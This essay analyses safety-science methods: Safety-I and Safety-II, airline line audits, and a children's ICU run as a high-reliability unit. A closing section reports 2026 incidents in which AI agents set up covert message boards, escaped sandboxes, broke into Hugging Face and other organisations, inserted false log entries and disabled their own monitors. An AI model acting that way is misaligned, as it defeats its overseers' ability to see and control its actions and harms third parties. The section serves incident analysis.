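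Other researchers in healthcare have defended Safety I without rejecting Safety II. Lawton (2018), in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, argues that people should not dismiss Safety I just because hospitals have failed to live up to its original philosophy of "systems thinking". Provan, Woods and colleagues, in *Safety II professionals*, drop the contrast between what goes right and what goes wrong, and describe the two approaches as centralized control and guided adaptability. That seems an improvement to me, since both are things a manager can do.

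Verhagen and colleagues respond to Leveson's charge that Safety-I is a straw man. They accept that the label may lump together many schools of thought, but still find the distinction between Safety-I and Safety-II useful for deciding how to manage different kinds of work. Checklists and strict routines suit a specialized clinic that performs the same operation on similar patients. A team treating someone with several interacting illnesses needs more freedom, and extra safeguards may only complicate its work. They also suggest that hospital meetings about deaths and complications should include some cases that went as expected, so that staff can see how colleagues handled similar risks successfully.

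Few studies seem to have used Safety-II to design an intervention and then tested it. Researchers have applied FRAM in many settings, but they often struggle to show that the work improved, partly because it is hard to decide what would count as improvement. Verhagen and colleagues find it paradoxical to judge a Safety-II programme by whether harm falls, because that is a Safety-I measure. They propose assessing an organization's abilities instead, perhaps with portfolios like those teachers use to assess professional skills. Hollnagel names four such abilities: responding, monitoring, learning and anticipating. His slides include a questionnaire on which staff report whether they keep a list of possible events and regularly practise their plans for them.

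Abilities like these are worth assessing, and a hospital could assess them every month. But if a ward scored better each year while harming just as many patients, its staff would have reason to doubt the questionnaire. Researchers would find out whether the abilities matter by checking scores against harm, which does not commit anyone to Safety-I. Airlines have gone further than hospitals in collecting data on ordinary work.

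### A shortcut in 3,000 successes

Leveson warns that people who skip a step without harm will conclude that skipping it is safe. Hollnagel and colleagues also worry about shortcuts, which they say lead to many bad outcomes when they accumulate and combine with poor supervision or a failure to identify hazards.

Suppose nurses give a drug 10,000 times and one patient comes to harm. The nurses should have a colleague check the label first, but they skip the check in 3,000 of the 9,999 successes and in the one failure.

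| | Successes | Failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped the check | 3,000 | 1 | 3,001 |
| Made the check | 6,999 | 0 | 6,999 |

Somebody who studied only the successes would find 3,000 occasions when nurses skipped the check and no harm followed, and might decide that the check was a waste of time. If they investigated only the failure, they would find that the nurse had skipped the check, and might well blame the omission. But nurses skip the check about 30% of the time, so even if it made no difference, there would be a 30% chance that the nurse had skipped it in the one case that failed.

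With both kinds of evidence, we can compare the failure rates, which are 1 in 3,001 without the check and 0 in 6,999 with it. One failure is too few to show that the shortcut is riskier. By the rule of three, 6,999 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 2,300, which is worse than the rate we observed when nurses skipped the check. The evidence would favour even a theory that failures happen only when nurses skip the check by just 3.3 to 1 over coincidence (1 divided by 0.30, the share of cases in which they skipped it).

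If skipping the check doubled the risk, about 46% of failures would involve the shortcut instead of 30%. A researcher would need 65 to 70 failures to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. At one failure per 10,000 doses, that would take more than 650,000 doses.

The hospital could learn something much sooner by observing what the check catches. Suppose that in the 6,999 cases where nurses made the check, a colleague caught the wrong drug seven times. If nurses pick up the wrong drug equally often when they skip the check, then about three of the other 3,001 patients received a wrong drug, and two of them escaped harm. An observer could begin to see this after a few thousand doses, quite possibly before anyone was harmed. She would need to identify wrong drugs as a hazard beforehand, as Leveson recommends, and to study doses that harmed nobody,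 as Hollnagel recommends.

She should also ask the nurses when they skip the check. Three is probably too high an estimate if they skip it mainly with drugs that are hard to mistake for anything else, and probably too low if they skip it mainly when the ward is short-staffed and rushed.

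## Airlines: what the study of ordinary flights has found

Airlines would have to wait even longer than hospitals to learn from their failures. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's jet airliners had 388 accidents in 244 million departures, or about one in 630,000 flights, according to Boeing figures reproduced in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019). Because accidents are so rare, airlines have developed ways to study the flights on which nothing went wrong.

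### An observer in the cockpit

The best-established method, the *Line Operations Safety Audit* (LOSA), grew out of an evaluation of training at Delta Air Lines. According to the FAA, the airline formed a partnership with the University of Texas at Austin in 1994 to find out whether a three-day course in teamwork changed how its crews flew. Observers rode on scheduled flights in the jump seat, a spare seat in the cockpit, and at first mostly rated how well the pilots worked together. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) describe how the researchers later added threats and errors to the audit. A *threat*, such as bad weather or an aircraft malfunction, comes from outside the crew, while an *error* is the crew's own. Crews deal with both every day, so the audit concentrates on how they handle them.

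The observers are typically pilots with extra training. Johnson writes in *A Brief History Of Line Operations Safety Audits* that they do not interfere unless they see a grave danger to people or property. *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (Flight Safety Digest, 2005) stresses that the audit is nonpunitive. Pilots who feared punishment would follow procedures strictly whenever someone was watching. Even without that fear, a stranger in the cockpit may make them more careful, so the audits probably undercount errors.

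The FAA advises airlines to set priorities by how common each threat is and how well crews manage it. If many threats come from the dispatch office, for example, that office may need attention, or its procedures may conflict with the pilots'.

In a published audit of Regional Express, an Australian airline, observers watched 30 crews on 57 occasions and recorded an average of 4.9 threats per flight, AeroSafety World (2007) reported. At IranAir, observers recorded an average of 2.19 threats per flight across 132 flights, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. They noted at least one threat on 73% of the flights, and half of all the threats arose before takeoff. These averages don't show which airline was safer, because the airlines flew different aircraft on different routes and their observers may have counted threats differently.

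Audits of this size reveal common difficulties but not rare ones. A hazard that arises on one flight in 1,000 would have an 88% chance of not appearing on any of IranAir's 132 flights.

In 2013, PARC/CAST, a joint working group of US regulators and industry, used a much larger collection, with LOSA data from 9,155 flights worldwide. Bad weather was a threat on almost 60% of normal flights, and crews completed only one flight in ten as originally planned.

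*Unstabilized approaches*, in which the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise not properly set up to land, have contributed to crashes. According to the working group's figures, crews landed with everything within limits after 87% of unstabilized approaches. After another 10%, they landed safely but exceeded some limit, for instance by touching down slightly late. They broke off and climbed away for another try in only 3% of cases, and in 98% of those go-arounds they also exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps.

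A pilot who went by experience would conclude that continuing to land is safe and that going around is messy. NASA's managers reasoned similarly from Shuttles that came back with damaged seals. These airline landings would not appear in an accident database, but an airline that knows about them can see that its pilots need more practice at going around, as well as a rule telling them to.

### How often crews deal with malfunctions

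The working group also reported that observers had noted a malfunction as a threat on 20% of normal flights. Earlier research had implicated human error in 70% to 80% of accidents, and the taxi company Uber had cited the prominence of pilot error to argue that air taxis should become fully autonomous as soon as possible. Jon Holbrook, a researcher at NASA, used the 20% figure in what he called a thought experiment, to show what Uber's argument left out.

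He estimated that human error was involved in about 310 of the 388 accidents (80%), and that pilots had managed a malfunction on about 48.8 million of the flights without an accident (20%). By this count, crews dealt with a malfunction on some 157,000 flights for every accident attributed to human error.

Holbrook was right that accident statistics alone cannot show whether removing pilots would make flying safer. But most of the 48.8 million malfunctions would not have caused a crash even if the crew had ignored them, so that figure is not the number of accidents pilots prevented. If one in 1,000 would have caused a crash, pilots prevented about 49,000 accidents in ten years, or about 490 if it was one in 100,000. LOSA observers cannot determine which is closer because they never see what happens when nobody responds.

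It is also unclear how many of the 20% required the crew to act. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, describe these as malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention", but the working group's chart lists them only as threats. FAA guidance groups malfunctions with faults that an airline knows about before departure and may legally fly with. If the observers did the same, some of the 20% were faults that the crew only had to keep in mind.

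The comparison is also lopsided because it counts what pilots did well on uneventful flights but not their mistakes. LOSA records both, so a fairer comparison would include flights on which one pilot created a danger and the other removed it.

### Interviews and flight recorders

Holbrook and colleagues then asked what pilots and controllers do. They interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights at a US airport and asked each to describe a specific unexpected event. The pilots talked about working out early when they would need to "buy time", or preparing to go around in case the aircraft ahead was slow to leave the runway. Pilots who hit a bird would report it on a shared radio frequency. This was extra work and didn't help their own flight, but it warned the crew behind them.

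The team also interviewed 12 experienced control-tower staff. Ten said they showed resilient performance at least once in every session at their position, and nine said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that no procedure specified. These answers are hard to interpret because the controllers were rating themselves and had just attended a presentation on resilience engineering. Their answers about incident reports are more informative. All 12 had filed reports, but none had used one to describe what went well, because they saw adapting as "what they get paid to do".

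Flight recordings don't depend on people's memories or on how modestly they describe their own work. In an earlier study that Holbrook and colleagues cite, researchers compared more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports with the published arrival routes. Only 12.4% stayed within 300 feet of the prescribed heights and one mile of the prescribed path all the way. The recordings don't show whether the other crews were avoiding storms, following a controller's instructions or flying carelessly.

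Holbrook's team used recorder data to look for problems that pilots had prevented. They trained a machine-learning program on 1,000 flights, half of which had been too fast at 1,000 feet during descent, to recognize the conditions that led to the excess speed. On some flights in the other half, the program's warning score rose and then fell, so the researchers checked what had changed in between. In one case, the aircraft had been descending unusually fast until the pilot slowed the descent, and its speed stopped increasing.

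This is a clever way to find a non-event, but a high score doesn't mean that the flight would otherwise have ended up too fast. The researchers deliberately chose a sample in which half the flights did. If only 1% of an airline's flights end up too fast, a score of 0.9 would correspond to a chance of only about 8% in everyday flying, even if the score were an accurate probability within the sample.

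Pilots must test their rudder and other control surfaces before takeoff, but they can choose when. In a second analysis, the team looked at when they did so. On 980 departures from Barcelona, nearly half the crews ran the test at the same 90-degree turn, onto the taxiway beside the runway. The researchers suggested that pilots wait for this point because they can see the queue for takeoff and have less to do. Confirming this would require asking the pilots.

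### Coding what goes well at American Airlines

ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, describes LOSA in its manual as a programme for managing human error. Observers code threats and errors, but according to Holbrook and colleagues they record what a crew did well only in free text, and not systematically. In 2018 American Airlines, influenced by Hollnagel's Safety-II, set up a Learning and Improvement Team (LIT) to code what crews did well too.

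American Airlines' *Charting a New Approach* (2021) gives results from 100 flights. Observers sorted what they saw into four groups: learning, planning, adapting and coordinating. These groups contained 27 specific behaviours, such as asking the other pilot for input. Observers also noted which pilot acted first and whether some pressure, such as weather or air traffic control, prompted the action.

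They coded 2,052 behaviours, or about 20 per flight. Nearly half were coordination and only 7% were learning, perhaps because an observer can hear pilots coordinate but can't easily see them learn. In 58% of cases the observers saw no pressure behind the behaviour. An audit built around threats could easily miss these behaviours, such as a crew discussing an alternative plan it never needs.

At first the observers often disagreed. When four of them coded the same two written reports, all four chose the same behaviour only 27% of the time. They agreed on the phase of flight only 52% of the time. The two most experienced observers agreed on nearly everything, so the problem was partly inexperience. The team wrote a codebook and trained later recruits with it, after which reviewers corrected only about 15% of the behaviours the recruits recorded. Former LOSA observers needed about six months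 to stop looking mainly for errors, and the team began to recruit people who had never done LOSA.

The total also depends on how the team divides up what it sees. While cleaning the data, the team added about 500 entries by splitting long descriptions into separate behaviours. It removed 110 entries because they showed only that the crew had followed standard procedures. This makes sense if the aim is to study what procedures leave out, but it means that a properly done checklist isn't counted. Routines can also catch errors, as repeating the arresting-gear settings aloud did on the aircraft carriers.

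To the team's surprise, crews showed the fewest coded behaviours when the first officer was flying and the captain was monitoring. Yet when the team surveyed 102 pilots, 38% said the crew performed better when they themselves were monitoring, and 14% said it did when they were flying. Captains favoured monitoring especially strongly. The differences between roles arose partly because American's data list the captain as the flying pilot whenever the aircraft is on the ground, where observers recorded over 44% of the behaviours. The differences were smaller in the air. Fewer behaviours could mean that the pilots were communicating badly, or that a captain with time to think left fewer things to sort out.

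The airline has used the results mainly in training. Instructors received examples of how crews had handled turbulence, tailwind takeoffs and go-arounds, and the team's material also went into simulator scenarios and leadership courses. Interviews with eight pilots showed that captains' beliefs about complacency differed from what the airline taught, and the team urgently reported this to its superiors.

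The Flight Safety Foundation has tried to spread this approach through a programme called Learning From All Operations. In a July 2021 white paper, quoted by Informa Markets (2021), it wrote that "data collection needs to expand from a focus on hazardous events" to include routine flights. Darby (2014) had already pointed out in *Right Flight*, a review of Hollnagel's book in the Foundation's magazine, that many national authorities barely have the resources to investigate accidents, let alone flights on which nothing seems to have happened. American budgeted 36 pilot-days a month for its team, plus part of an analyst's time, and planned about 100 more observed flights and 50 interviews for 2021. A small airline might struggle to spare that much staff time.

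### Do these programmes prevent accidents?

No study appears to have shown that an airline had fewer accidents because it observed its ordinary flights. Neither American nor the Foundation seems to have published results in 2025 or 2026 that would settle the matter.

Flying became safer as LOSA spread. The US commercial fatality rate fell by 83% in the decade or so to 2007. The FAA then set out to halve fatalities per 100 million people on board by 2025, and Coville, Guruswamy and colleagues (2024) report in *Safety II White Paper* that it succeeded. But over the same decades airlines also acquired more reliable engines, better simulators and systems that warn pilots of terrain and other aircraft, so the overall decline doesn't show how much of the improvement, if any, came from watching crews at work.

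Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, when there is one fatal accident per ten million flights, a safety measure can take up to six years to show up in accident statistics. By then, thousands of other things will have changed. A controlled comparison would avoid that problem but take longer. Suppose the rate is two fatal accidents per ten million flights, the figure they give for passenger jets, and a safety programme halves it. Even if half the world's jet flights had the programme, researchers would need about 470 million flights to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At the traffic levels of 2007 to 2016, that would take 19 years.

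A single airline could learn almost nothing from its own accidents. At these accident rates, and with a million flights a year, even a decade without a fatal accident would favour the programme by less than 3 to 1.

It would be much easier to test whether the programmes reduce a more common problem. Suppose that 4% of an airline's approaches are unstabilized and that training based on LIT's examples halves this. Comparing about 1,100 flights by trained crews with 1,100 by untrained crews would give the same 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The airline would need somewhat more flights if it counted several by each crew, since these tend to resemble one another. It should also choose at random who trains first, because volunteers may already be more careful. Many airlines already collect the necessary recorder data.

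Even if the training worked, the airline would have to assume that fewer unstabilized approaches mean fewer crashes, which accident investigations give some support for. There is less reason to assume that crews make a flight safer by showing more of the behaviours LIT coded, since a crew may coordinate a great deal because it planned badly. Researchers could check whether crews who show more of these behaviours have fewer unstabilized approaches in similar weather and traffic. But at a rate of 4%, American's 100 flights would have included only about four such approaches, far too few to tell.

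## A children's intensive care unit: a safety gain that was not kept

Researchers can count more harm in a large children's intensive care unit than at an airline, because one or two of the unit's patients die in a typical week. At one such unit in the United States, two doctors gave bedside staff unusual authority over treatment. Deaths fell and few staff quit, but the unit later returned to conventional practice.

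*Mitigating Hazards Through Continuing Design* (Madsen, Desai and colleagues, 2006) presents the unit as a case study of how people design an organization. The figures come from *A case of the birth and death of a high reliability healthcare organisation* (Roberts, Madsen and colleagues, 2005), which evidently describes the same unit. Daved van Stralen, a physician who co-wrote the 2005 paper, appears to have been one of the unit's two founders. He published his own account in a 2008 article, *High-Reliability Organizations*, which also covers a nursing home.

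### How the unit worked

A university medical centre hired the founders in 1989 to build the unit around its existing nurses and respiratory therapists, who manage breathing machines. One founder had been a naval aviator during the Vietnam War and the other a paramedic in a big-city fire department. The unit began with seven to ten patients at a time and had about twenty within four years. In 1996 it admitted 1,704 children. Its transport teams brought in about half of them, from an area more than three times the size of Vermont.

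In the conventional medical model, a physician gathers information, makes a diagnosis and orders a treatment. A critically ill child can deteriorate before those steps are complete, so the founders taught nurses and therapists to act on early signs, watch how the child responded and adjust. Anyone who wanted to try a therapy had to explain its benefits and risks, set a time limit for judging it and say how they would recognize failure. A senior doctor was always available, either immediately by phone or in person within 20 minutes. Colleagues came when someone called for help, and nobody complained about false alarms.

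Part of the training dealt with how the absence of visible trouble could mislead staff at the bedside. Once treatment took effect, a child often looked stable, and some staff took this for recovery when the child's body was only just compensating for the illness. Van Stralen also reports that staff lost their awareness of risk and made more errors when the unit had few patients or no high-risk patients. Warnings could also make staff too vigilant. At one stage the team kept adding interventions and ended up treating the effects of its own treatments.

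The founders brought most of their methods from the Navy and the fire service, and adopted HRO theory only after seven years, to explain those methods. The unit was therefore not a planned test of the theory.

### Did the design save lives?

According to Haavik and colleagues, Madsen and colleagues found that mortality fell while the unit was changing and that very few nurses and therapists left. The 2005 paper puts staff attrition at about 5% and 1996 mortality at 5.2%, compared with 7.8% mortality in a national survey of units with more than 18 beds. On 1,704 admissions, that is about 89 deaths instead of 133, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

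But neither rate is adjusted for how ill the children were. The same survey found a mortality of only 4.1% in units with fewer than six beds, probably because small units send their sickest patients elsewhere. This unit's policy was to take any child whose doctor asked, and it refused fewer transfers as it grew. A unit could lower its mortality from 7.8% to 5.2% without preventing any more deaths, by admitting one extra child in no danger for every two it already treated. Accepting more transfers could also have raised this unit's mortality, since in the early days children who arrived by transport died at about twice the rate of those from inside the hospital.

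Three children died on the way to the hospital within six months in 1993. The transport service's medical director then had staff insert a breathing tube before departure in any child whose airway might fail. He also replaced blood tests and X-rays with a quick five-point examination of the child's breathing. Roberts and colleagues report that no child deteriorated in transport while the programme lasted.

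People often start safety programmes just after a run of bad luck, and the figures then tend to improve whatever anyone does. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. If the risk had stayed the same, and the service had carried as many children after the change as before it, there would have been a one in eight chance that all three deaths fell in the earlier period. Securing a child's airway before a long journey is a plausible way to save lives, so the change may well have worked. But the director imposed it as a rule, which a conventional hospital could also have done, so the fall in deaths is weak support for moving decisions to the bedside.

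### Why the unit went back

Madsen and colleagues stress that the design never became self-sustaining. The unit's leaders had to keep shielding it from outside pressures and from a parent hospital that worked differently. Junior doctors came and went every month, and surgeons used to giving orders sometimes reacted angrily to bad news. Nurses could report such behaviour on a form that went up their own chain of command and down the physician's, which protected them from reprisal. Unlike aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, which have natural barriers against outsiders, a hospital unit has to keep building its own.

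Published accounts agree on who ended the design but differ on when. According to Roberts and colleagues, the unit ran as an HRO for 11 years. Both founders then left within a year of each other, and the doctors who took over restored the conventional model. Van Stralen writes that five new doctors had joined during the first eight years and had never accepted the design. They thought that trusting bedside staff was naive and that a physician who let others decide would seem to lack knowledge. On his account, the reversal began before the founders left, so some of the doctors whose work contributed to the 1996 figures may already have been following the conventional model.

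Several of those who took over had worked in the unit during its good years. They rejected the design because they considered it unsafe to let decisions move to nurses and therapists, and they found the founders' rapid cycle of observing, deciding and acting confusing. Reason's point that people take non-events for granted does not explain this rejection well. It is unclear from either account whether they knew the mortality figures. Even if they accepted all the figures, they could have credited good nurses and modern medicine.

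The successors' worry also deserves consideration. Roberts and colleagues wrote that in this unit "there was no wrong decision", because staff learned something from whatever they tried. A doctor responsible for a dying child might reasonably find that alarming. The successors have not published their side, and the story comes from someone who was probably a founder and from researchers sympathetic to his methods.

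By Roberts and colleagues' account, the reversal went unnoticed. It brought back the model that doctors learn in medical school, so it looked normal. Therapists could no longer suggest treatments, and doctors criticized some for trying. More therapists left, and the unit, which had once required a year of intensive care experience, began to hire new graduates. Van Stralen adds that as staff made fewer decisions, they also made fewer observations, particularly of early signs of trouble.

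Roberts and colleagues say that infant mortality, length of stay and returns to the unit after discharge all got worse, but they don't give the rates. The mortality rates would have been useful, because deaths were common enough to be informative. If mortality had risen from 5.2% back to 7.8%, about 1,400 admissions before the change in management and 1,400 after it would have given an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. The unit admitted about 1,400 children in ten months. An analyst would still have had to adjust for how ill the children were, especially as the mix of patients changed at about the same time as the management, when the unit started caring for heart surgery patients and opened a sedation service.

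### Two explanations of a quiet record

When a hazardous workplace has no accidents, either the staff prevented harm or there was little danger to begin with, and the lack of accidents does little to show which.

Suppose a hospital ward goes three months without a preventable error seriously harming anyone. One explanation is that staff make 40 dangerous errors in that time and miss one in 100, which would harm 0.4 patients on average. Another is that they make only four and miss one in 20, which would harm 0.2 patients on average. If errors occur independently, the chance of harming nobody is e^−0.4, or 67%, under the first explanation and e^−0.2, or 82%, under the second.

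Bayes' rule tells us how far to change our minds. If we began by thinking the two equally likely, our confidence that the staff prevented harm should now be

0.67 / (0.67 + 0.82) = 45%

The quarter without harm has made us slightly *less* confident in the staff, even if they caught 40 dangerous errors. Danger occasionally gets through, so an absence of harm is always slight evidence that there was less danger. A whole year without harm would lower our confidence in the staff to 31%.

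Suppose an observer is present for a tenth of the ward's work and counts the dangerous errors that staff catch before they cause harm. On average, she should see about four if the staff are preventing harm and 0.4 if there is little danger.

| What we know | Chance if staff prevent harm | Chance if there is little danger | Confidence that staff prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody harmed in three months | 67% | 82% | 45% |
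| The observer also sees three caught errors | 20% | 0.6% | 96% |
| The observer instead sees none | 2% | 68% | 2% |

(The chances in the last two rows are for the observer's count alone.) We learned far more from a few days of watching than from a year without harm. This result depends on the observer recognizing which errors were dangerous. If she counted every misplaced form, she would find many "caught errors" even on the safest ward.

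Van Stralen, one of the unit's founders, found a quicker way to make the same point after he left to become medical director of a nearby nursing home for severely disabled children. The staff there did not believe that their work was high-risk or that the children could die. He invited all of them to a picnic in the parking lot for two or three hours. They were stunned and said they couldn't go because a child's airway tube might block or come out, or a child might fall out of bed. Imagining what would happen if they stopped working made them realize that they had been preventing deaths.

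A children's intensive care unit is clearly dangerous, so the rival explanation for this unit's safety gain is that conventional care would have coped with the danger just as well. Caught errors can't rule this out, since nurses in conventional units catch errors too. Ruling it out would require comparing the two kinds of care, which the history of a single unit does not allow. Between 1989 and 1996, the unit also roughly doubled its number of patients, its staff gained experience and medicine advanced. Any of these changes could have affected its mortality.

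Researchers could use other units as a comparison if they adjusted for how ill the patients were, but units that volunteer may already be better run. To avoid this problem, a hospital group with ten units could introduce the design at two of them every six months, in random order, and compare each unit with its own past and with the units still waiting. If a new drug reduced deaths everywhere, deaths would also fall in the waiting units.

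A unit that drops the design also provides evidence about its effect. If deaths rise when it does so and fall when it takes the design up again, luck and general progress become poor explanations. Few hospitals would agree to this as an experiment, but more units will drop the design anyway as founders leave and managers change their minds. Researchers could learn from these cases if the units kept consistent records throughout.

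The nursing home came closest to repeating the original project. In five years it went from four children on simple home ventilators to forty on the hospital type. According to Van Stralen, the ratio of staff to patients stayed the same and errors did not increase, but he gives no error rates. The same doctor led the work in both places, so the two cases don't show how much of the result came from the design and how much from the doctor who taught it.

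### Hospitals that tried to become HROs

The earliest HRO studies largely left out hospitals. Haavik and colleagues suggest this may be because none clearly qualified. In 2009 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, set up a centre to turn health care into a high-reliability industry. Four years later two Joint Commission officials, Chassin and Loeb, wrote in *High-Reliability Health Care* that no hospital or health system had achieved consistent excellence throughout.

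Research on whether the approach works has lagged behind the enthusiasm for it. In 2015, Tolk and co-authors reviewed studies of high-reliability culture in health care and found, according to Haavik and colleagues, that researchers had concentrated on building better surveys. Few had developed interventions and followed hospitals over time to see whether a change in culture made them more reliable.

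A later study, *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021), did compare survey scores with harm. The researchers asked 95 children's hospitals how far they had put high-reliability practices in place, and got usable answers from 25. Hospitals with higher scores for safety culture had significantly less serious harm (odds ratio 0.63, 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.95). Hospitals with higher overall scores did not (0.91, 0.78 to 1.05), and neither did those with higher scores for leadership.

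The safety culture result is encouraging, but it is one of at least three comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely. Staff may also rate their hospital's safety culture highly because little harm occurs there. A table in *The role of QI collaboratives in neonatology*, a review of joint improvement projects, presents only the safety culture result, as a sign that high-reliability principles may make patients safer. It omits the finding that the overall score showed no clear link.

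Individual hospitals have reported large improvements. In *Supporting Safer Surgery*, Yaster, Peterson and colleagues describe a programme at Lurie Children's Hospital in Chicago, which performs more than 23,000 operations a year. The programme applied HRO principles and substantially reduced serious safety events around surgery. The hospital had started it after a cluster of 13 such events, so regression to the mean is again a concern. If a hospital averaged eight events a year, it would have 13 or more by chance in about one year in 16. If it started a programme after each such year, its count would typically fall by more than a third the following year even if the programme did nothing.

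No randomized trial of a hospital-wide HRO programme appears to exist. Kathleen Sutcliffe, who helped formulate the five principles of mindfulness, was still cautious about hospitals' progress in 2022. The editorial *High reliability organising in healthcare* (Myers and Sutcliffe, 2022) is subtitled "still a long way left to go".

Narrower projects have been easier to assess. The neonatology review lists one in which 43 sites tried to stop children's breathing tubes from coming out by accident. The rate fell by 24%, from 1.135 to 0.862 per 100 days on a ventilator. This too was a before-and-after result, but such accidents are frequent enough for a controlled comparison. The unit that Madsen and colleagues studied had about nine children on ventilators at a time, so at the original rate it would have had about three such accidents a month. If 13 units of that size gave nurses more authority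 while 13 others waited their turn, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 24% fall within six months. In practice they would need somewhat more units, because accident rates already differ between units.

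## AI agents' unauthorized actions in 2026: events that passed unnoticed

In 2026 several leading AI developers disclosed that their systems had broken into other people's computers, in some cases months earlier. A nurse can see at once that a child's breathing tube has come out, but a company may not learn of such a break-in until it searches its records weeks later.

An *AI agent* is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running code or opening web pages. An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, which may include dangerous things like breaking into software. Developers usually run dangerous evaluations in a *sandbox*, a computer environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it.

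### Sixty-eight days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It had intended to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

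The trouble started in May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI calls this an improvised message board. The dates below come from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
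| 12 May | Left the first message, asking for a missing file | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet from an environment meant to prevent it | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the software service | On-call staff traced an alert to the evaluation and its message board, and advised that stopping the run was not required |
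| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff found signs of a break-in and rebuilt the service, which erased the board |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new board | Evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Unaware of the attack |
| 19–21 July | Gained control of a group of OpenAI's own computers | An alert on 19 July led to the discovery, and OpenAI went public on 21 July |

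The alert came 68 days after the first message, but an agent had written an unexpected file to the service as early as 20 April, 90 days before the alert. The attack on Hugging Face was nine days old when OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI took three more days to find evidence that its own agents were involved. Separate activity inside OpenAI's network, unrelated to Hugging Face, had set off the alert that led to this evidence. OpenAI would probably have found out soon anyway, because the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.

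### Why the early sign did not reach the July responders

Some people at OpenAI had known about the agents' messages for more than five weeks when the software service failed on 4 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

OpenAI has only partly explained this, and it was still reviewing its procedures when it published its report. One reason seems to be the way it classified such behaviour. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE, the company said it had historically treated misalignment (AI behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions) "largely as a research question" to write up in publications. The security staff who dealt with the outage were looking for a break-in and found one, whereas a research team that saw agents passing notes might have thought it had an interesting finding.

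That can't be the whole explanation, because the on-call staff in June were responding to a security alert and identified the message board themselves. Eight days later the leaders of a security response apparently didn't know about it. NASA had a similar gap between engineers and managers during Columbia's last flight.

The July repair met the usual standards of computer security. Staff took the service offline, fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator control, and reported it to the software's maker. But they did not change the agents. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorized communication had risen sharply during one of the training runs for the model that led the attack. Agents using that model set up a new board the day after evaluations resumed.

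The earlier board ran for 53 days before the outage, but the new one led to an attack on another company within three days. Anyone judging the new board by the old one's known effects would have expected it to overload a server.

### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

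The investigation supports OpenAI's description of what the agents did but offers little evidence about how OpenAI missed it. OpenAI set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and the company's own investigation was out of scope. The investigators saw only one agent's record from before the service was rebuilt, which showed agents using a message board on 26 June. Several OpenAI researchers told them that these models had tended to create such boards since at least May, but it is unclear whether the researchers knew this in May or learned it later. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of the late-May sighting and the June decision, though these admissions reflect poorly on the company.

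The investigators had the records but still found it difficult to work out what had happened. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had AI agents read most of the material. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. METR estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, which the agents under investigation had inserted while testing ways to disguise their actions. All the false entries it found were small and easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its own monitors see.

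The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Many agents had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Nobody at OpenAI had yet realized that an attack was under way.

### Other cases that came to light late

A long series of disclosures followed the Hugging Face attack. Most of the dates below come from Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Anadolu Agency's July report *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* dates the earliest Anthropic case to April. SiliconANGLE gives the dates for the German wiki. The sources for three OpenAI incidents in June and October are Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA vulneraron sitios y gastaron fondos* (2026), Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*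 and TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*.

| What happened | When | When the developer found it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models broke into three organizations during tests | From April | Unknown | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test | May | Unknown | 18 September |
| OpenAI's agents used a German programming wiki as a message board | From 24 May | Unknown | Early September |
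| An OpenAI model took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government site | 17 June | 13 August | 15 October |
| An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Unknown | 24 September |
| An OpenAI model spent test currency from a stranger's wallet | 26 June | September | 15 October |
| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | Unknown | 9 October |
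| OpenAI's agents switched off or weakened monitoring in two coding jobs | 3 and 6 October | Unknown | 20 October |

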